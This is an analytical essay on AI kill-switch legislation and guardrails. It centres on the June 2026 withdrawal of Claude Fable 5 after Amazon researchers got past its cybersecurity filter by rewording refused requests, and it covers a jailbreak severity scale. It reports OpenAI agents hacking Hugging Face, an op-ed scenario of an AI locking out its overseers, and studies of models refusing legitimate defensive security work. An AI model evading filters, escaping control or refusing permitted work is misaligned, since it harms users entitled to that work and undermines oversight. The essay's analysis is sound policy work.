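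The substitute may come from another hosted service. Thinh Nguyen, the law professor who made this point about runaway agents, told USA TODAY that the software connecting an agent to its model, called a harness, can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere. He thinks the only guaranteed way to stop such an agent would be to shut down the whole internet. A guaranteed stop is a very high standard. If every leading American developer suspended the same dangerous capability, an attacker would have to use an open-weight model that is some months behind, and that lag is long enough to cover a suspension of a few days while developers repair a fault.

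Misuse may be over before a shutdown order arrives. Thierer considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to solve cyber intrusions. The bill's terms partly support his view, because a company has 15 days to report an incident, and the clause on deaths and damage applies only after the harm has occurred. One of the criminal groups described earlier took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A person who has already obtained instructions for a weapon can still use them after the model goes offline.

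Lieu's bill does not prevent a company from acting before the government does, and CISA could set a shorter reporting deadline for urgent cases only if Congress allowed it. Long hacking campaigns leave more time for a shutdown order to work. An order could have cut off the activist who spent a month hacking European political organisations using stolen credentials, but closing the affected accounts would have been enough. A late shutdown order is most useful after a first successful attack, when others might copy the method.

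### Attack and abuse

A switch that can stop a widely used model is a target for attackers. Researchers who proposed chip licences in 2024 warned that cybercriminals might exploit a badly implemented switch, according to Slashdot. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it.

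The danger depends on the switch's design. If all chips required a licence from one regulator, a thief would need to steal only one set of keys. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this because, as Anadolu Agency explains, each company would carry out orders itself and the department would have no direct access to its servers. An attacker would have to break into each company separately or deceive its staff with a forged order. Companies already need a stop command to run their services, so a law requiring one adds little risk unless it makes the command easier for outsiders to reach.

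A government might also misuse the power. Thierer considers a mandatory switch over any information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it, and raises concerns about free speech. TechRound describes a recent case that supports his concerns, in which the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation against the company for its speech.

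The bill offers some protection, since its triggers are written down, the response must be proportionate, Congress receives a report and a court can review the order. But the order takes effect before a judge considers it, and a company could lose weeks of business before winning its case. Some triggers are also vague. An official looking for a pretext might claim that a model had concealed an "intention" from a monitoring system, which would be hard for the company to disprove. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) finds it "dangerously unclear" who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. Lieu and Moran's text names the official and lists the actions, so the complaint applies mainly to when those actions would be justified.

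Foreign governments have reason to worry because an American shutdown order can cut off their hospitals and companies. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Published shutdown triggers might reassure foreign governments more than improvised orders do, though these governments would have no vote on either.

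### Thierer's false baseline

Thierer also fears that the law would become a "lowest common denominator" that everyone tries to meet but not exceed. Companies would then have "a sort of false baseline of safety" instead of competing to be safer. This objection comes closest of all to the charge of security theatre, because it concerns what people would believe about safety once a switch existed.

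Supporters see the requirement as a minimum. MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, calls the bill a commonsense safeguard. Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters wanted companies to maintain the ability to slow or stop their models, and compares the switch to a car's brakes, which make it possible to drive fast. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but it doesn't answer Thierer's objection, because people can want a measure and still overestimate it.

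Thierer offers no evidence that a shutdown rule would make companies neglect other protections, and it seems unlikely to, since a company that must be able to switch off its model must still satisfy customers, insurers and courts about its filters. His worry is more convincing when applied to the switch itself. The bill provides for audits after an emergency order but does not expressly require drills beforehand. Unless CISA's rules require them, a company could formally comply with a switch that nobody has tested on all the servers that run the model, including its partners' servers.

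## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two newest models, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Within a week, the episode tested a guardrail (the cybersecurity filter on Fable 5), a usage restriction (the ban on foreign nationals) and a shutdown.

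### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times and that officials had not objected.

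Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that other companies' leading models worried him too. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

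The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Herrera and Nolan report that the government gave the company a choice between fixing the bypass and withdrawing the models.

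At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online.

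Anthropic could not apply the ban on foreign nationals because it had not already verified its users' nationality. If it had, it could have kept serving Americans, but a foreign intelligence service could still have evaded the ban by using an American's account.

### The government's reasons

The government did not publish the order or its reasons, and the Amazon report was not published either. Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter and published it on 16 June. In it, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government's case therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser.

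Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He described export controls as a reluctant last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts his account with Anthropic's. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

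Officials were also worried about China. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Mythos had reached a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan report that the Washington Post identified the organisation as a South Korean telecommunications firm and said the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. Anthropic's side said it had promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

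These reasons deserve some weight. Officials had just learned that a filter protecting one of the world's most capable hacking models had failed within days of its launch, and they could not quickly rule out worse failures. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

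An administration official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That would justify singling out Fable 5 only if the bypass unlocked abilities that the other models lacked, and Anthropic denied that it did. Some critics suspected a different motive because the Pentagon had earlier declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated.

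### The legal basis

Before the letter became public, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* correctly identified its likely basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security found no precedent for using one against every foreign national in the world.

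Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in specified countries, including China and Russia. Neither is an obvious reason to deny access to Canadian civilians.

It is also unclear whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export. Users receive answers, but the weights never leave the developer's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

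The government could reply that distillation lets a foreign company copy a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would probably fail. The export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code (the machine-readable form of a program), even though an engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.

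Anthropic obeyed the export-control order at once, while objecting in public. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. Another company might ask a court to block such an order before complying, so the speed of this shutdown is weak evidence that the export-control power would work as quickly against a company that resisted. Lieu cites the improvised use of that power in support of his bill.

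### What the bypass produced

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the task differently. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing repairs.

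Moussouris denies that this was a guardrail bypass, arguing that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Yet she also told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that the researchers had been trying to get past Fable 5's guardrails. Both statements can be true if the prompts were ordinary defensive requests blocked by an overly strict filter. But a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same output. The technique is a jailbreak, however little harm it could do, because it reworded a refused request to get it past the filter.

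Anthropic disclosed that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that such demonstrations can give attackers a blueprint but also help defenders (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). He said only the Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks. He added that Fable 5 could not search the entire core of the Linux operating system for flaws, and that Amazon did not claim to have made it do so.

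Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic also asked eight models for the exploit demonstration, and all of them produced it, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The Kimi K2.7 result matters most for the argument about substitution, because a foreign attacker could run a downloaded copy whatever Anthropic or Lutnick did.

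Anthropic was an interested party, because it had confidentially filed to go public, had recently been valued at $965 billion, and needed to persuade the government that the bypass was minor. It did not say how many attempts each model needed. Anthropic classed the bypass as within its safety margin of probably harmless requests. That is a lenient judgement of the filter, because the company lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block.

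The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement would be good evidence for the company, since the same department issued the order, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. It also concerns the safeguards in general and does not confirm the comparison with weaker models.

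Even if the comparison is accurate, it covered only flaws that weaker models could also find, so it could not show whether the same technique would have led Fable 5 to flaws that only it could find. The comparison supports Anthropic's claim that the bypass, as Amazon demonstrated it, gave attackers almost nothing new, but it is weaker evidence about how far a determined attacker could have taken the technique.

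### The security professionals' letter

On 14 June, Stamos and other security professionals published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures that evening. SC Media later counted 126, at least 26 of them from current or former chief security officers. By 16 June the total was nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

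The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. They said other models, including Kimi, could do the work that had alarmed the government, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Their experience makes them credible on how defenders use such tools, but they are much less credible on what Amazon found, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the report.

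Zack Korman, who co-founded a security company, replied that the letter's statements contradicted each other. He also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic gave it only to Glasswing members. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

The signatories face a dilemma, because if Mythos-class models are not exceptional, defenders lost little when Anthropic withdrew them, but if they are, the government had more reason to worry about a bypass. The best answer is that the two models posed different problems. Even after the bypass, Fable 5's filters kept users away from the exceptional abilities, while Glasswing partners were using those abilities in Mythos 5 to repair important software. On this view, the order harmed defence most by taking away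 Mythos 5, which Amazon's bypass did not involve.

### How access returned

Talks in Washington were deadlocked by 16 June. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts say no company can yet build. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

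*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to three conditions set by Lutnick. It would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised to let government testers examine its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

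The technical remedy was a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and any answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need, according to the company. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to stop this behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and the extra false positives that Anthropic accepted partly support her prediction.

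The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would handle a new one. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, a user who tries the reported technique may get much the same help from it. By Anthropic's account, then, blocking this behaviour prevents almost no harm. The block may still be useful if the stricter classifier also catches more dangerous requests that use a similar disguise.

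### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute might have been shorter if the government and Anthropic had agreed beforehand on how to judge a jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that scores a jailbreak on each of four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | It gives expert-level help with severe consequences |
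| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns it into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or its finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

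The scores together produce a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. When the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to find and use.

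Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have scored high, because the example assumes no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's test results, the Amazon bypass would also get level 0, since existing models could produce the same output. The company that wrote the rule benefits from this verdict, but the rule is sensible, because a jailbreak that adds no uplift cannot add much harm. However, testers can score only what someone has demonstrated, so a dangerous technique may score zero if the researcher stops after an easy example. The officials who worried about Fable 5 could have said that they feared exactly this. Outside assessors would need more than 90 minutes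 with the model to find out how far the technique goes.

### The critics' argument applied to Fable 5

The critics' argument begins with capable, motivated misusers, and the episode provides almost no evidence about them. The people known to have used the bypass were researchers. Officials feared that hostile states would find it too, which is plausible, but the published accounts do not identify any that had.

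The filter gives more support to the premise about evasion. It refused the direct request but failed within days when researchers presented the task differently. However, the researchers obtained only help that other models also gave. Nobody could evade the shutdown, because Anthropic ran every publicly available copy of Fable 5.

The critics' best evidence is that other models could do the work described in Amazon's report. A user who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same evening, or download Kimi K2.7. The shutdown therefore probably prevented very little harm from the reported behaviour. The most advanced abilities of Mythos 5 had no ready substitute, but nobody had shown that the bypass unlocked them.

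Nobody knows whether the suspension prevented any other misuse. Press accounts from June describe no attack that used the bypass before 12 June and none that the shutdown interrupted. But an attacker who gave up, or who would have found a more serious bypass later that month, would not appear in those accounts. Chinese developers who distil American models also lost access. Moussouris wrote in July that losing access had inconvenienced them without slowing them down, but it was too soon for anyone to have measured the suspension's effect.

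Withdrawing Fable 5 on the first evening is easier to defend than keeping it offline for more than 18 days. In an invented example, officials think there is a 2% chance that the technique would unlock Mythos-level hacking, and that attackers would then do $5 billion of damage before Anthropic could repair the fault. Withdrawing the model would avoid an expected loss of $100 million, which might justify a few days offline. If tests then lowered the estimate to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $5 million, and keeping the model offline would be much harder to justify.

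The last premise is that a measure's sponsors present it as protection and that it has a drawback. The drawback is clear, since Anthropic says the recall affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. As for the protection, Anthropic had acknowledged at the launch that some jailbreaks would probably always be possible, so the bypass did not disprove its claims about the filter. The government presented the withdrawal as a national security measure but never published evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models it left online. The shutdown was close to security theatre as a response to the behaviour Amazon reported, but it was a real barrier, with an unknown benefit, as a short precaution against a worse bypass.

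## False assurance and the cost to legitimate users

Critics who call guardrails and kill switches security theatre conclude that weak measures do harm because people trust them. These critics usually treat three separate claims as one: people take more risks because they feel protected, companies do no more than the law requires, and attention moves away from better defences. Guardrails also do harm by blocking legitimate users, whether or not anyone trusts the guardrails, and there is much better evidence for this harm.

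### Whether weak measures make people careless

The clearest sign of extra risk-taking comes from the developers. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available because it trusted the classifiers that distinguish the model from Mythos 5. Its Sonnet 5 shows blocked users a message that states the policy openly. Mike Loukides, a technology writer for the publisher O'Reilly, quotes it: "Our intentionally broad safeguards allow us to deliver more capabilities faster".

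This policy is sensible if the safeguards work as well as the company believes. Suppose a developer would publish a model with an uplift of 0.04 without a filter, but one with an uplift of 0.10 with a filter. If the filter prevents 80% of the added harm, the remaining uplift is 0.02, and the public is safer than it would have been with the weaker model. If the filter prevents only 50%, the remaining uplift is 0.05, and the public is worse off. The break-even point is 60%. A developer that overestimates its filter can therefore increase total harm even though the filter stops some misuse.

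The evidence about users is thinner. Nolan warned that OpenAI's downloadable classifiers could create a false sense of security, because experts feared that attackers could study the weights to find ways past them. That was a prediction, and nobody had checked whether businesses that installed the classifiers became less careful. Nolan also reports that Claude is popular with businesses partly because of its reputation for strong guardrails. Buyers evidently rely on that reputation, but it may be deserved. A researcher could test whether believing in a safeguard makes users less careful by giving two groups of office workers the same AI agent, telling only one group that a filter protects it, and comparing how much access each group lets it have.

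Thierer's fear that a legal minimum would become a "false baseline" is also a conjecture, because the relevant laws are too new to test it or have not passed. Where there is no clear minimum, companies have sometimes done more than the law requires. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions on Fable 5, though no American law required it to. China's Commerce Ministry proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot then released models with weaker offensive abilities, while the ban was still a draft. But companies may be cautious because they don't know what a government will do next. A fixed rule would remove that uncertainty, so Thierer could still be right about what happens once a rule is in place.

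The claim about attention has some support. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained that companies were investing heavily in testing models, and policymakers were looking for a threshold of computing power, when the most useful defences lay elsewhere. But that effort would not necessarily have gone into better defences otherwise. Developers pay for filters, software companies pay for patches and governments pay for biosecurity, so money spent on one seldom comes out of another. Legislators' time is more limited, and legislators who had passed a kill-switch law might feel that they had dealt with AI, though nobody has shown this happening.

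### Safety claims that outsiders cannot check

Some safety advocates make the opposite criticism, that companies now rely too much on safeguards whose strength outsiders cannot judge. Until 2025, leading developers mostly argued that their models could not help much with biological weapons. That year Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI accepted that their most powerful models might, and began to argue that safeguards would prevent misuse. Outsiders could test the old argument by questioning the model, but to test the new one they would need to know how often the filters fail, whether they run on every service, and whether a thief could steal the model's weights.

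The companies published very uneven evidence for the new argument. Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI published a fair amount about how well their filters worked. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its filters, and xAI announced filters without explaining what they were. The advocates who object to this want stronger safeguards and more proof. Like the critics who call the safeguards theatre, they distrust company assurances, but they would be dismayed if a company responded by dropping its filters.

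Outside evaluators had a related problem testing Fable 5 in June 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's programming agent recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Anthropic also required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests.

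These evaluators wanted to measure the model's capabilities, not the strength of its filters. But anyone judging the danger of a failed filter has to know what the model behind it can do, and the evaluators had no access to Mythos 5. Government testers do get such access, but the public depends on what they or the company choose to publish.

### How often guardrails block legitimate work

When malicious requests are rare, nearly all the requests a filter blocks can be harmless, even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks it along with 50 harmless ones. The filter has blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, but 98% of the requests it blocked were harmless.

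Loukides was one such user. He set up Claude to read about a dozen technology news sites each day and summarise the important articles. After a couple of months, Sonnet 5's safeguards began to block the task. When he asked why, Claude's explanation cited a description of one site as covering "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". Models' explanations of their own behaviour are not always reliable, but the task worked once he reworded the descriptions and opened a new conversation. Every further request in the old conversation failed, including one to save his corrected file. He accepts that no filter can be perfect, and objects mostly to not knowing what is allowed or when the rules will change.

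Several organisations have measured how often this happens. The figures for Fable 5 come from tests at its launch, before Anthropic adjusted its classifiers.

| Who measured | Model and task | Refused or sent to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Three models from 2024, defensive security work | 12.2% |
| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5, a mixture of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5, long tasks using software tools | About 35% |
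| Vals AI | Fable 5, biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The 35% looks too high. The evaluators reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. If 35% of tasks had been diverted, the overall pass rate would have been 21.0%, but they reported 22.0%, which implies a share nearer 15%. All of these diversion rates are higher than Anthropic's launch figure, which was an average of at most 5% of sessions, but the tests contain more science and security than most people's conversations do.

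Almost all the legitimate users hindered by guardrails work in a few professions. Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. The overall index score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. A fallback can therefore help a lot, since a scientist who gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8 loses much less than one who gets a refusal.

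*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on security work. It analyses 2,390 legitimate requests that students made while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in an American college competition. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing its weak points) and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of all requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

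The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, and 11.6% of the rest. Removing the statement from the same requests cut refusals to 13.7%, so the gap was not only due to students explaining themselves when asking for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate claims of authority with jailbreaks. A model should give little weight to a claim it cannot verify, but counting the claim against users penalises those who are telling the truth.

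The models in the study are two years old, and the researchers counted vague, generic answers as refusals, so 12.2% overstates how often a model refused outright. More recent evidence is anecdotal. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, Franceschi-Bicchierai quotes a researcher who complained that even asking for a code review triggered the guardrails. The developers of a program called OpenWorker write in *Open models open harnesses open security* that when they asked for a security review of their own software, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to complete it, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did it instead. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, urges security teams to measure how often models refuse their requests but publishes no refusal rates itself.

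### Whether guardrails bind defenders more than attackers

A false positive does more harm when it blocks a defender whose attacker is not held back by any guardrail. Critics most often cite the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), hosted models blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

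Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, told CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that restricting defenders while attackers keep capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". Cisco Talos calls the time that defenders lose a "safety penalty" and advises them to use models whose safeguards they control themselves. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in companies rebuilding their defences. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that security researchers were already leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. By September, refusals were pushing security vendors to combine several models or host open-weight ones, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026).

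The asymmetry argument holds only if attackers have a substitute about as good as the hosted model and defenders can't get around the block. Hugging Face's experience is poor evidence about attackers' substitutes, because the intruders turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which no criminal could have downloaded, running in a test with their safety filters off.

It is better evidence about defenders, but it is mixed. The block stopped legitimate work at Hugging Face during an emergency, though the company found another model. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI announced that it had admitted the company to its trusted access programme. That was too late for the emergency, but a defender who joins such a programme beforehand may never be blocked. Nobody has published how many applicants these programmes accept or how long they take, and those figures would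 help measure the disadvantage more than another anecdote would.

Critics also tend to overlook that an open-weight model is available to both sides. If an attacker and a defender both fall back on GLM-5.2, the hosted model's guardrail has kept both from using the better model. The guardrail puts the defender at a disadvantage only if the attacker gets past it with a jailbreak or a stolen account, or if the defender finds it harder to switch models. Cisco Talos makes a good case that many defenders would find it harder, since hosting models is Hugging Face's business and most companies don't do it. But it also lists services that will run an unrestricted model for a customer, so a company with some money can prepare if it plans ahead. Hugging Face recommends doing so, and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

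The models attackers use as substitutes may also get worse. Tencent cut back the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged the leading models by the least in Raschka's comparison of general ability, so a model can be close to the leaders in most respects and still be less useful to an attacker. Older models are still available, however. In October researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Defenders who moved to Chinese models depend on the same developers, though Ding and Anderson report that the new versions are better at defensive work.

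### Defence at the point of harm

Many critics would rather put the effort into stopping attacks where they do damage. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a malicious website. The email may be an ordinary request to click a link. The model that writes it has no access to the website, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. An email scanner or a list of malicious web addresses can catch the malicious link, which is the harmful part.

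Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering. Anthropic came close to that when it launched Fable 5, which suggests that the argument is right that near-certainty requires such broad refusals, but that a company may accept them for a while on one model and one subject. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also think that a developer can identify malicious accounts afterwards much more easily than it can judge single requests, because it has hundreds of requests to examine.

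Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* again places the main defences against misuse outside the model, and favours making society more resilient over restricting who has the technology. Rescorla likewise wants policy to focus on the effects of misuse. Schneier went further in July 2026, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. He called restricted access, blocked queries, export controls and mandatory kill switches "all futile", because most apply in only one country and do not affect models that people run themselves. He wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking abilities, so that defenders can use the best ones. But he concedes that American companies may be a few months ahead, and a guardrail can prevent harm during that time.

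A downstream defence works whichever model the attacker used, even if he used none. The attacker in the earlier example has a 5% chance of success without a model and 15% with one. If a filter blocks every such attacker but half find an equally good substitute, it prevents five successes in every 100 attempts. If companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests, and this halves every attacker's chance, the screening prevents 7.5 successes per 100 attempts without any filter. It would prevent some even if AI models did not exist.

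Much of the evidence that downstream defences are incomplete too comes from Rescorla himself. He writes that nobody can reliably detect much of the malicious content that AI generates, and that detection is imperfect even for sexual images of children. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society, which has to adapt to them. A recent test suggests that even carefully securing a network may not be enough. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI said in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, acting autonomously, had compromised a simulated company network that was hardened against attack and had no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The network was only a simulation, but the result makes it harder to argue that patching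 and hardening can replace limits on the models.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes the newsletter Jural Networks, defends combining the two kinds of protection. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agrees that many safeguards belong in the system around a model or the setting where people use it, but argues that some belong in the model and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe the same division in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* from the perspective of traditional engineering, where engineers judge a self-driving car, for example, by the roads and weather it will meet. In the DNA example, using both the filter and the screening prevents ten successes in every 100 attempts, more than either does alone. Narayanan and Kapoor do not really dispute this, since they say that training models to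 refuse is not useless.

Richard Horne, who heads the National Cyber Security Centre, gives qualified support to the argument that restrictions give defenders more time. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'* reports that he thinks AI hacking tools can benefit defenders if they are properly secured. Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos Preview, used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. The earlier Opus 4.6 had found 22 in another version. The comparison is rough because the two versions contained different code, but Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Schneier could reply that Mozilla found the flaws because it had access to the model, not because others were denied it, but the restriction still mattered because it kept attackers from getting the same list on the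 same day.
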